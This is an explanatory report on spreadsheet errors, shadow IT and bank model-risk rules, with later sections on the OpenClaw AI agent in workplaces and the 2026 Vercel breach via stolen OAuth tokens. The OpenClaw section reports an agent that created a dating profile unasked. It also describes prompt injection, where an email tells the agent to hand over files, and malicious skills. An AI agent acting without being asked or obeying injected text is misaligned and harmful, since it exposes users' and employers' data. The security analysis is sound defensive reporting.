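People who check spreadsheets often miss errors. In another of Panko's experiments, students had only one task, which was to find errors he had planted in a spreadsheet. They found 63% of the errors when working alone and 83% when working in groups of three.

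A low error rate per cell can produce a high error rate per spreadsheet. If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 formulas, the chance is over 99%. Panko's review, *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, reports that audits from the mid-1990s onwards found errors in about nine out of ten spreadsheets in real use.

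Errors are not really independent. People copy formulas down columns, so one slip can produce 500 wrong cells in one spreadsheet while another has none. Auditors also disagree about what counts as an error. *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2009), by Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson of Dartmouth College, covers 50 working spreadsheets and reports errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition. For example, typing a number directly into a formula is bad practice, but the formula gives the right answer until somebody needs to change the number.

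A manager can't predict how much damage spreadsheet errors will do from the share of wrong cells or the share of spreadsheets with an error. In a second study, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2009), the same researchers took 25 spreadsheets from five organisations, corrected the errors they found and measured how much the results changed. They could confirm no errors in ten of the spreadsheets, but found 117 in the other 15. About 40% of those errors changed no results, and many of the rest affected figures that hardly mattered. A few had very large effects, and the largest changed a figure by more than $100 million.

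Even that difference loses money only if somebody would have decided differently with the right number. Suppose one of Panko's students had forgotten that the crew has two people. The bid for the lava rock wall would have come out at about $1,310 instead of $1,685. If a competitor bids $1,200, the builder loses the contract either way. If the best competing bid is $1,500, the builder wins the contract because of the error and makes a profit of $14 on three days' work.

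None of these studies measured how often an error changed a decision. To do that, researchers would have to find out how people used each spreadsheet and what they would have done without the error. A management task force and a Senate subcommittee both tried to do this at JPMorgan, with access to emails and witnesses, and the answer is still unclear. Audits probably also miss some of the worst errors. An outsider can see that a formula refers to the wrong row, but may not know the business well enough to notice that it leaves out a category of cost.

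### Why famous failures are a poor guide

Most people know about spreadsheet errors from lists of disasters such as Fortune's *Damn Excel* (2013). It puts the London Whale next to a well-known economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, whose spreadsheet left five countries out of an average. Reinhart and Rogoff had found that economies with public debt above 90% of national income shrank by 0.1% a year on average. Three economists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst recalculated the figure as growth of 2.2%. Most of the difference came from disputed choices about which years to include and how to weight the countries. The spreadsheet error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points, but it is the best remembered part because it is easy to explain and impossible to defend.

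An error gets onto such a list only if somebody finds it, somebody else makes it public and the result is newsworthy. Small errors aren't newsworthy, and most companies have no reason to disclose their errors. A retailer that lost 16,000 customer records to the same row limit could have reloaded the file and kept quiet, but Public Health England had to explain why the national case count had suddenly jumped. The lists therefore leave out nearly all errors and make the typical one look far more damaging than it is.

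They also get cause and effect partly backwards, since some spreadsheets look dangerous mainly because a disaster led someone to check them. JPMorgan's staff found the faulty formula only after the bank had decided to drop the model, according to a passage quoted by Dear Analyst, a podcast about spreadsheets. By then the portfolio had lost billions and people were reviewing everything connected with it. Had the trades made money, the formula might have kept using a sum instead of an average for years, and nobody would now cite it.

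Kwak points out another filter within the organisation. If the JPMorgan model had doubled the VaR instead of halving it, the traders would have hit their limit, complained and had someone inspect the formulas. People check inconvenient numbers more closely than convenient ones, so even if a builder is equally likely to err in either direction, the errors that survive will tend to suit whoever uses the spreadsheet. Kwak concludes that banks probably understate their VaR as a rule, by an unknown amount.

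The audits are better evidence than the disasters of how often home-made software goes wrong, because they examine spreadsheets that weren't chosen for the damage they caused. But the audits are small and cover only organisations willing to let a researcher look. A company that suspects its spreadsheets are a mess is unlikely to agree.

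## What organisations did with earlier shadow systems

In late 1981, employees at Bank of America started buying personal computers and claiming them as office supplies, because the bank's data-processing budget did not cover them. The purchasing department noticed in the summer of 1982, after unusually large bills arrived from a computer retailer. The bank then set aside a budget for small computers and made the IBM PC its standard.

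Some unapproved systems ended less well for the people who had brought them in. Researchers have since studied why staff bypass the IT department and what happens when someone finds out. Banks have spent about two decades trying to control the spreadsheets their staff build.

### Why staff built their own systems

Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 publications from 2000 to 2018 and counted how many named each cause of shadow IT. The two most common causes, named by 41% each, were official systems that were inflexible, faulty or short of functions, and IT departments that did not understand what the business needed. Employees' wish to do their jobs better, or the example of their colleagues, came next at 30%. About a fifth of the publications cited slow IT departments, and as many cited technology becoming easier for staff to obtain and use. A later review, Raković, Sakal and colleagues' *Shadow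 IT* (2020), adds that staff mostly use shadow systems for non-routine work that the official ones cannot handle.

These percentages show how often researchers wrote about each cause, not how often it operates. The evidence is also mostly qualitative. Of the 107 publications, 45 were case or interview studies, only five were experiments, and 22 had no data.

Improving the official systems may not stop employees from using shadow systems. Klotz and colleagues cite a study in which people who used shadow systems found the official system just as useful as non-users did. For example, an accounts clerk may have no complaint about the company's invoice software and still build a tool that saves half an hour a day.

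Stricter rules have a similar weakness, since many employees do not know the existing rules. In one study in the review, 80% of the employees who broke IT standards did not know they were doing so. In another, four of nine organisations had no policy that covered shadow IT. Klotz and colleagues concluded that a complete ban would rarely be reasonable, because the organisation would lose the productivity and new ideas that such systems bring. They made an exception for critical processes and highly regulated businesses.

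### Whether managers underestimated it

The same review's introduction contains the claim that chief information officers (CIOs), the executives in charge of IT, "vastly" underestimate the extent of shadow IT. Canale and Soulis present this as the review's conclusion, but it is not a finding from the 107 publications. The only source cited for it is a 2015 news article. An article with the same headline, TechCentral.ie's *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015), reports a study by the network equipment company Cisco.

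Cisco monitored traffic on the networks of its large corporate customers between January 2013 and July 2015. According to Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma*, IT departments estimated that their companies used 51 cloud services on average, but the true number was 730. A later count, reported by the trade publication CIO Dive, put the estimate at 91 and the true number at around 1,120.

Cisco collected the data through a service it sold for this purpose, and an analyst at the research firm Forrester disputed the results, putting shadow IT closer to 30% to 40%. A count of services also gives a site that one employee tried once about the same weight as a site that holds the whole customer database. Managers very probably did underestimate how many services their staff used, but the fourteenfold gap is much weaker evidence of how many important systems they had missed.

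### What happened to 27 systems after discovery

Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020), in *Leaving the Shadow*, traced 27 shadow systems in companies with headquarters in Germany or Switzerland. They conducted 35 interviews, most of them in 2015 and 2016, with people who had built, used, paid for or supervised the systems. They compared the cases to see which combinations of circumstances went with which outcome for the system.

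| Outcome | Systems | Usual circumstances | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased out and not replaced | 4 | Serious problems, few users, a task that mattered little | Route-planning computers in a recycling company's trucks |
| Replaced by another system | 11 | Serious problems, few users, a task that still had to be done | An Excel tool that helped a reinsurer's sales staff close contracts |
| Kept and moved to the IT department | 4 | No serious problems, many users, an important task, strict IT rules | A system that distributed market data within a bank |
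| Kept by the department that built it | 8 | No serious problems, an important task, relaxed IT rules | A bank's database of customers for marketing |

The systems that organisations dropped usually had two problems. Their technology was outdated or fitted badly with other systems, and they depended too heavily on one employee, consultant or supplier. A company could often tolerate one of these problems, but seldom both. The recycling company's truck computers, for example, ran on an old version of Windows. A consultant had offered them at a price that proved too low, and then the software supplier went bankrupt.

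Companies were less likely to drop a system if it had many users. They dropped two of the eight widely used systems, compared with 13 of the other 19. When a system was good enough to keep, who ran it depended largely on how strict the company's IT rules were. The bank with the marketing database had lenient rules on hiring outside IT suppliers, so the marketing department could keep developing the database with its own consultant, although the IT department wanted more control.

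Relations between employees and the IT department affected how well a shadow system was replaced. At one IT services company, an employee had built a planning database that became unreliable and that only its builder understood. Managers involved the builder in creating the new system instead of treating the old one as an offence, so they kept the builder's knowledge. At other companies, the IT department took over shadow systems in a hostile way, which created distrust.

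The sample was small, and Fürstenau and colleagues chose cases that interviewees considered critical or revealing. Most cases rested on one person's account, with little documentation to check it against. The proportions in the table are therefore not estimates for companies in general. Organisations also often discover a shadow system because it breaks down, so discovered systems are probably faulty more often than shadow systems in general. A spreadsheet or database that works well can stay hidden for years.

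### How a spreadsheet control programme works

Many banks and other large companies set up programmes to find and control important spreadsheets before they broke. A typical programme has seven steps. Suppose a bank's finance team uses a spreadsheet to work out how much money to set aside for loans that customers may not repay.

1. **Search.** The bank scans shared drives for spreadsheets and asks each department which ones it relies on. The scan finds far too many files, so staff filter out those without formulas, macros or recent use. The scan also misses files on drives that it does not cover, and the questions miss whatever people forget or prefer not to mention.
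2. **Inventory.** Staff list the loan spreadsheet with its purpose, its location, the sources of its data and the reports that use its results.
3. **Ranking by consequence.** The bank asks what would happen if the result were wrong. The loan spreadsheet feeds the published accounts, so it ranks high, while a holiday rota ranks low.
4. **A named owner.** One person becomes responsible for the spreadsheet, and the bank names a successor when that person leaves.
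5. **Change control.** The bank keeps the approved version in a folder that few people can edit. Anyone who wants to change a formula records the reason, and a colleague tests the new version before it replaces the old one.
6. **An independent check.** Somebody who did not build the spreadsheet tests its formulas, data and assumptions.
7. **Retirement.** When a proper system takes over the calculation, the bank archives the spreadsheet and removes access to it, so that nobody goes on using last year's version.

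Ranking spreadsheets by importance makes the rest of the process manageable. If the inventory lists 5,000 spreadsheets and an independent check takes three days, checking them all would occupy nearly 70 people for a year. Checking only the 200 most important would take about three people. But the rank usually depends on what the owner reports, and owners have a reason to understate a spreadsheet's importance because a high rank means more work for them.

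The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which American bank regulators issued in April 2026, describes most of these steps for financial models. It ranks models by their purpose and by how much business depends on them. The people who check a model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before the check is complete if it considers limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

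Researchers have paid the least attention to retiring shadow systems. Only 3% of the publications that Klotz and colleagues reviewed discussed taking a system out of service, compared with 27% that discussed setting policies.

### From Sarbanes-Oxley to the Bank of England

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. The Act does not mention spreadsheets, but many companies used them to prepare their accounts, so they had to show that those spreadsheets were under control. In 2004 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers advised companies to make an inventory of their spreadsheets first, then match the controls to each one's use and complexity.

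Bank regulators approached the problem through guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from models that are wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly in April 2011. They defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates. A calculation could meet this definition in any software, including a spreadsheet. According to a blog post by the software company Mitratech, most institutions read the definition as covering many of the tools that their staff had built.

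The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, published its own principles (SS1/23) in May 2023. They took effect a year later for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. The regulator also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex calculations that influence important decisions but do not count as models.

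### What replaced the American guidance

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter and more permissive text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

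The guidance now counts only "complex" methods as models and excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheet would still count because it applied statistical theory to estimate losses, although the mistake in it was one of simple arithmetic. The same mistake in a spreadsheet that only adds up costs would fall outside the guidance, however much money depended on the total. The consultancy KPMG told clients that the narrower definition allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping", meaning that banks can take many items off their lists.

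The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators called "novel and rapidly evolving", so each bank has to decide for itself how to control agents. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out that the general expectation that banks manage their risks still applies to such tools. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, complained that bankers would have to sort out the problems of agents alone.

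Part of the gap closed on 4 November 2026, when the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help its examiners assess agents and generative AI at banks. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The OCC suggests ranking systems by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people oversee them, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

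The framework applies the reasoning behind the spreadsheet programmes to agents, but banks are not obliged to follow it. The law firm Morrison Foerster advised clients that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

### Fewer errors or more records

It is hard to say whether two decades of these programmes made spreadsheets more accurate. The best-known audits, by Panko and the Dartmouth researchers, measured errors at one point in time. To test a programme, researchers would have to compare error rates before and after it began, or compare spreadsheets it covered with similar ones it did not.

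In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office reported that companies whose auditors had to examine their internal controls corrected their published accounts less often than exempt companies. This is the closest thing to a measured result, but it concerns Sarbanes-Oxley as a whole and does not separate spreadsheet errors from others. The exempt companies were also smaller, with fewer accounting staff.

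Supervisors' findings are less encouraging. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the faulty model in January 2012, nine months after the American guidance came out. The OCC fined the bank $300 million the next year, partly for inadequate development and implementation of models. The bank had carried out the independent review that the guidance called for and recorded what was wrong, but had not corrected it.

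The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, also addressed spreadsheets in its 2013 principles on how large banks should collect and report risk data. It asked banks that rely on spreadsheets for this work to have effective controls over them. The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply, but in November 2023 the committee reported that only two of 31 banks complied fully. Most of the principles concern other matters, such as governance and old computer systems, so a bank could fall short even if it controlled its spreadsheets well. Still, the result shows how slowly even rich and closely supervised organisations bring scattered systems under control.

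There is better reason to think that one step, the independent check, works. In the earlier example, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas had a 63% chance of containing an error. A reviewer who caught errors as well as one of Panko's students working alone would cut that chance to 31%, and a group of three would cut it to 16%. With 500 formulas, the chance of an error would still be more than 50% after the group's check. Professionals might catch more errors than students, or fewer if they had many other spreadsheets to check in a short time.

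The programmes therefore probably reduced errors in the few spreadsheets that somebody inspected formula by formula and corrected. For the rest, they mainly produced an inventory of names, owners and ranks, which does not correct formulas and can reassure managers who assume that a listed spreadsheet has been tested. The inventory is still useful when something goes wrong. If the loan spreadsheet produces an absurd figure at the end of the quarter, the finance team can look up whom to phone, where the data came from and which reports to hold back.

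## OpenClaw on work computers in early 2026

OpenClaw, a free AI agent that anyone can install, began as a hobby project, and less than three months later several technology companies had banned it. By contrast, banks had years to find and list the spreadsheets their staff relied on.

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. It was called Clawdbot by January 2026, when it became popular. Anthropic complained that the name resembled Claude, so Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. Reports from those weeks use Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw for the same program.

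### What runs on the user's machine

The core of OpenClaw is a program called the gateway. According to freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, it runs in the background on the user's own computer or on a rented server. The user links the gateway to a chat service such as WhatsApp, Slack or Microsoft Teams and messages the agent there as they would a colleague. The gateway runs the loop between the model and the tools and posts the answer in the chat. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, and the user supplies the key or subscription that pays for it.

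*The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* (Balilti, 2026) describes how this could work in an office. An employee installs the agent on a Mac at home, chats with it through WhatsApp and connects it to the company's Slack. The employee can then ask from anywhere what last quarter's revenue was. The agent searches the company's channels, reads the confidential documents and sends back a summary through WhatsApp. The company manages neither the Mac nor the WhatsApp account, so the summary never passes through its tools for detecting leaks.

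OpenClaw also remembers things from one conversation to the next. According to Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*, it keeps its long-term memory, settings and skills in text files on the machine, and it can rewrite these files itself. The user doesn't have to explain the same job twice, but after a few weeks of office work the memory may well contain customers' names and prices.

A skill is a folder with written instructions for a particular task, including which tools to call. Users can write their own or download other people's. Kaspersky found that the project's early catalogue had no moderation, so anyone could upload a skill. An employee who installs a downloaded skill lets a stranger give instructions to software that can run commands on the employee's computer.

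Like the clerk's invoice agent, OpenClaw normally has all of its user's access, unless the user sets up a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. Ross McKerchar, head of security at the cybersecurity company Sophos, points out that anyone who can message the agent effectively has its permissions. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, he explains that a second login step on the employee's email does not help much once the agent is inside.

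### What the 22% figure counts

The most quoted figure on OpenClaw at work comes from Token Security, which also paid for one of the Cloud Security Alliance's surveys. Balilti, who leads a research team there, reported that 22% of the company's customers had employees actively using the agent. Balilti's page is now dated October 2026, but the finding is from January, and SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks* (2026) reported it on the 29th.

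Token Security's 22% figure is a share of companies, and one user was enough for a company to count. If Token Security had 100 customers with 1,000 employees each, and 22 of those customers had one user each, the figure would be 22%, but only 22 of the 100,000 employees (0.022%) would be using OpenClaw. Business of Tech (2026), a news service for companies that run other firms' IT, nevertheless told its audience on 2 February that about 22% of *employees* at the customer companies used it. In this example, that would be 22,000 people, a thousand times as many.

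Balilti does not give the number of customers, so 22% could mean 11 companies out of 50 or 110 out of 500. The customers were also unusual employers, because they had all bought software for controlling automated access to their systems. Those that Token Security names include several software and online businesses, where people tend to try new tools early. The analysis took less than a week, so it may have missed some users, especially those who ran the agent on a home computer and connected it to few company accounts. Balilti writes only that employees were "potentially" outside their security teams' view. Most of this use was probably unapproved, because hardly any company could have reviewed the program by then, but Token Security did not report checking this.

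OpenClaw still spread very quickly. The name Clawdbot was less than a month old when Token Security found the agent at more than a fifth of its customers. The project's stars on GitHub, where it publishes its code, rose from about 60,000 in late January to 247,000 by 2 March. Starring a project is like bookmarking it, so stars measure interest better than use.

### How companies responded

Several companies acted against OpenClaw before they knew of any harm. Wired reported in February that Jason Grad, the head of Massive, a small company that sells internet proxy services, warned staff on 26 January to keep the agent off company hardware and away from accounts linked to their work. None of them had installed it by then.

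An employee of the software company Valere suggested OpenClaw on 29 January in an internal channel for new technology. The company's president quickly replied that OpenClaw was strictly banned. Valere's chief executive, Guy Pistone, told Wired that an agent on a developer's machine might get into the company's cloud services and its clients' data, including credit card details.

The harshest threat came from a Meta executive, who told members of one team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The executive described the warning to Wired anonymously, and the account doesn't establish that Meta had a company-wide rule.

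In early February, the South Korean internet companies Naver and Kakao and the second-hand marketplace Karrot (Danggeun in Korean) told employees that they were restricting OpenClaw. Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices, and a representative told Financial News (2026) that the aim was to protect the company's information. Asia Business Daily also reported the restrictions, along with the opposing view that people should build and test such agents as much as they can. In March, the Chinese government moved to restrict OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks.

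These rules cover different things. Massive's notice would forbid the set-up in Balilti's example, because the home Mac connects to a work account. A rule about work devices and the internal network might not forbid it, if read literally. The Meta executive's reported wording mentions only laptops. Employees could easily take any of these rules as permission to run the agent at home, where it could still read the company's Slack.

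Jan-Joost den Brinker, chief technology officer of Dubrink, a compliance software company in Prague, bought a separate machine where employees could experiment with OpenClaw. The machine had no connection to the company's systems or accounts, which limited both the damage the agent could do and the work it could perform. Den Brinker told Wired that the company was not using OpenClaw to solve business problems.

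### What Valere learned

About a week after the ban, Pistone let Valere's research team run OpenClaw on an employee's old computer to look for weaknesses and ways to fix them. The team recommended two simple precautions: limiting who could give the agent orders, and putting a password on its control panel if the panel was reachable from the internet.

The team had no such fix for prompt injection, in which, for example, an email tells the agent to hand over files from the user's computer, and wrote that users have to "accept that the bot can be tricked". Strictly limiting who can give the agent orders doesn't solve this, because an attacker only has to get the agent to read their text. A company could stop the agent reading outside email, but then the agent couldn't summarise the inbox.

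Despite this finding, Pistone was optimistic and gave a team 60 days to find out whether Valere could make the agent safe enough for business. The test was a small exercise by one company and did not measure how often the agent fell for such a trick. Researchers have since run safety tests on agents of this type.

### What happened and what might have happened

The best evidence of actual harm concerns malicious skills. McKerchar reports that attackers had already used them to infect users' computers with password-stealing software or backdoors. Cisco's AI security researchers also tested an outside developer's skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. McKerchar names no employer that lost data through a skill, so harm to companies is harder to establish than harm to individual users.

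Even without an attacker, an agent can do something its user never wanted. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and connected it to websites for agents. Luo later discovered that it had created a dating profile and was screening possible matches. This was embarrassing and unrelated to work, but an agent with access to a customer list could likewise act without being asked.

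Much of the alarm was about weaknesses that attackers could have used. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet with no password. Anyone who found one could read the owner's conversations and take the keys to connected accounts. McKerchar cites a separate count of more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations exposed on the internet. Neither figure shows how many intruders got in, or how many of the computers belonged to employers. Many users' credentials were also stored in unencrypted files, according to TechTarget.

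The executives at Meta, Massive and Valere were responding to possible harm, and none of them told Wired of a breach at their own company. The bans could still be reasonable, because a company that waits for evidence of harm may not act until its customers' data has been compromised. In January 2026 a ban also caused little disruption, since few people depended on the agent yet.

It is hard to make OpenClaw safe and keep it useful. Ben Seri, a co-founder of Zafran Security, told Fortune (2026) that "the only rule is that it has no rules", and experts told the magazine that this freedom was what excited people. McKerchar thought that even organisations with deep expertise would struggle to configure OpenClaw to be both reasonably safe and worth having. Sophos sells security products, including one that detects OpenClaw, but people close to the project were just as cautious. O'Reilly became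 its security adviser and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to a business.

### From hobby project to foundation

Steinberger announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation. The foundation launched in July, with the software company Red Hat among its founding members. It is an American non-profit with paid staff, which gives companies somebody to deal with besides one programmer and a group of volunteers. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, and OpenAI is a major donor, according to OpenClaw. The foundation wants OpenClaw to be neutral among model developers, but its independence depends partly on OpenAI keeping its promise not to interfere.

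The project has also fixed some of the early weaknesses. In a normal installation, the gateway now accepts connections only from the same machine, and on most chat services a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. OpenClaw's *Security* lists the exceptions and gives a command that checks an installation for risky settings. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, will not complete a network installation that would leave the agent open without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. That should prevent many of the open panels O'Reilly found.

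The Register, a technology news site, complained that version 2.0 still didn't switch on the sandbox automatically or encrypt stored passwords and keys. The new version also lets several people share a session, but its controls on what each person may do are not a security boundary. The project's documentation describes a personal assistant with one trusted operator for each gateway, and OpenClaw advises people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways and credentials. A department that shares one agent among employees who shouldn't all see the payroll is going against that advice.

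Version 2.0 is also easier to install, which may matter more for shadow agents than any of the fixes. The installer looks for AI subscriptions and keys already on the computer and offers to use them. On a work laptop, these could well be the employer's. IT departments that want to review the program also have trouble keeping up with its releases. Before version 2.0, the project had published 106 releases in 230 days, according to OpenClaw, or about one every two days.

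### Company versions and the bans

Larger companies started offering controlled versions within weeks. In March the chipmaker NVIDIA announced NemoClaw, which, according to ET Newsroom, runs OpenClaw in a sandbox and lets an organisation set rules for which files and network connections the agent may use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing its own agent based on the same software. It later announced Microsoft Scout, while also selling tools that help companies find unapproved copies of OpenClaw. Scout's agents have their own identities rather than using an employee's, so a company can in principle give an agent less access than the person it works for and distinguish the agent's actions from that person's in its logs.

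An organisation can also run the original OpenClaw software centrally. The United Nations University hosts it on its own servers, so users don't have to install it on their laptops. Each user gets an isolated workspace with a separate browser and a way to add keys for different models. The university does not mention having previously banned OpenClaw.

Of the companies in the news in February, Massive moved furthest towards accepting OpenClaw. It tested the agent on isolated machines in the cloud and soon released a product that lets OpenClaw agents browse the web through its services. Selling that product doesn't mean Massive lets its staff connect OpenClaw to company accounts, however. Kakao later made PlayMCP, its platform for developers of MCP servers, work with OpenClaw. Digital Today reports that the platform offers access to Kakao's own chat and calendar services, so customers can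 connect OpenClaw to them, but this doesn't show that Kakao's employees may run the agent on their work computers. There is little public evidence that any of the companies that restricted OpenClaw in early 2026 has since lifted the restriction.

Bans still seem to have been common that autumn. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, the project's 29 September announcement of its own version for companies, Lin (2026) wrote that IT departments in most organisations banned agents like OpenClaw altogether by default. The Slovenian magazine Monitor also described widespread company bans in *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka* (2026). Lin relied on feedback from organisations, not a survey, and was introducing a product, not yet at version 1.0, that was meant to solve the problem.

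## The Vercel breach of April 2026

The companies that restricted OpenClaw did so mostly as a precaution. At Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for software developers, an intruder actually got into internal systems through an AI agent service that an employee had connected to a work account. The agents ran on another company's servers, so a ban on installing agents on work laptops might not have covered them.

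The service was AI Office Suite, from a small company called Context.ai. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), dated 19 April, describes it as a consumer product, launched in June 2025, in which agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. These applied to the employee's account in Google Workspace, Google's package of email, documents and calendars for organisations.

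### How the attacker reached Vercel

The two companies agree on the main steps. In March 2026 an attacker broke into the cloud servers where Context.ai ran the product and probably copied some users' OAuth tokens, which gave the product ongoing access to their accounts. The attacker then used one of these tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account and from there reached internal systems.

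The chain of events may have started a month earlier. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen passwords, found that malware had infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who was looking for ways to cheat at the game Roblox. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* dates the infection to 17 February. According to the news site The Stack, Hudson Rock linked the infection to the breach because it had no record of any other compromise at Context.ai in that period. The inference is reasonable but unproven, and Context.ai's statement of 19 April does not mention malware.

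Some of the stolen data may have been circulating before Vercel announced the breach. One customer wrote on X that OpenAI had sent a warning on 10 April about a leaked key, which the customer said had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that this report comes from one person and does not prove that Vercel knew of the breach by then. According to TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'*, someone tried to sell the data the day before the announcement.

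| Date | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Context.ai launches AI Office Suite | Context.ai |
| Not disclosed | A Vercel employee signs up and grants broad permissions | Context.ai |
| 17 February 2026 | Malware infects a Context.ai employee's computer | Hudson Rock, in The Record |
| March 2026 | Context.ai finds an intruder, hires investigators, warns one customer and closes the product | Context.ai |
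| Not disclosed | The attacker uses a stolen token and reaches Vercel's systems | Both companies, without a date |
| 10 April 2026 | OpenAI warns a Vercel customer of a leaked key | One customer, in Trend Micro |
| 18 April 2026 | Somebody offers Vercel's data for sale | TechRadar |
| 19 April 2026 | Vercel announces the breach and names Context.ai as its origin | Vercel |
| 22 April 2026 | Vercel reports more affected accounts | Vercel |
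| 16 October 2026 | Vercel declares the incident closed | Vercel |

### What the attacker took

Vercel confirms that the attacker read some customers' environment variables. These are values that a program looks up when it runs, such as a database password or the key to a payment service. Developers store them with the hosting company to keep them out of the program's code. Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading its value once it was saved. The attacker read variables that didn't have that mark.

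Vercel wrote of a "limited subset" of customers and later added a "small number" of further accounts, but never gave a total in its bulletin. CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems* reported in April that Vercel had declined to answer questions and had not specified which systems the attacker entered. Even a few customers could have lost many passwords. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a customer with 50 projects might have as many as 1,500, although some would be harmless settings. Vercel told customers to replace their passwords and keys before deleting projects, because a stolen password can still work after the project is gone.

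The worst possibility was that the attacker had altered the free software that Vercel publishes. Developers download its Next.js framework more than nine million times a week, according to CyberScoop, so a malicious version could have spread far beyond Vercel's customers. Vercel checked its published packages with GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies and found no tampering.

It is less clear whether the sensitive variables were safe. In April, The Record quoted Vercel as saying it had no evidence that the attacker had read them. The October copy of Vercel's bulletin no longer contains that sentence, though it still describes only non-sensitive variables as exposed. Vercel may have removed the sentence just to shorten the text.

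Other claims go further than the bulletin. Check Point Research (2026) lists employee information and internal logs among the data the attacker accessed. The seller asked for $2 million and claimed to have source code, access keys and about 580 employee records. The seller used the name of ShinyHunters, a known criminal group, but members of the group denied involvement. An analyst at Google thought the seller was probably an impostor, though an impostor could still have had real data.

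### Where the accounts differ

Neither company has explained how the attacker used a token to take over the employee's whole account. A token normally lets an application do only what the user agreed to on the consent page, which is less than someone logged in as the user could do. Trend Micro notes that the route from the Workspace account to Vercel's internal systems is also undisclosed.

Accounts also differ on how the employee connected the product. Context.ai says the employee signed up for AI Office Suite. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice exposed 150M+ downloads, and 200K servers to complete takeover* instead links the breach to Context.ai's browser extension, which could search a user's Google Drive files. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security found the extension had its own OAuth grant. The employee may have used both the suite and the extension.

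The attacker may have had a second route into Vercel. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, described Context.ai as a Vercel customer. Hudson Rock found that the infected employee belonged to Context.ai's team on Vercel's platform, and suggested that the stolen logins had helped the attacker get into Vercel's infrastructure. Vercel's bulletin describes only the route through its own employee.

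Rauch also wrote that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai, and that malware was searching people's computers for keys to Vercel accounts. Vercel found other customer accounts with signs of compromise, but judged these compromises to be separate from the April breach. Vercel wrote in an early version of its bulletin, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), that they came before the incident, but later removed that wording.

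Trend Micro first dated the initial compromise to June 2024, then corrected the date to February 2026. This reduced the estimated length of the intrusion from 22 months to about two.

### How a forgotten grant becomes a risk

Suppose an employee connects a presentation tool to a work account in September, makes one set of slides and never opens the tool again. In March, the tool's maker still holds the token that gives it access to the account. Anyone who steals the token from the maker's servers can use it without seeing a login page or triggering a code request on the employee's phone. SecurityBrief UK quotes Yagub Rahimov, head of the security company Polygraf AI, as saying that the attacker "simply used a valid token exactly as it was permitted to be used".

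The risk grows with each connected application. For example, if a company's staff have left behind 40 such connections, and each application's maker has an independent 1% chance of losing its tokens in a year, the chance of at least one loss that year is about 33%.

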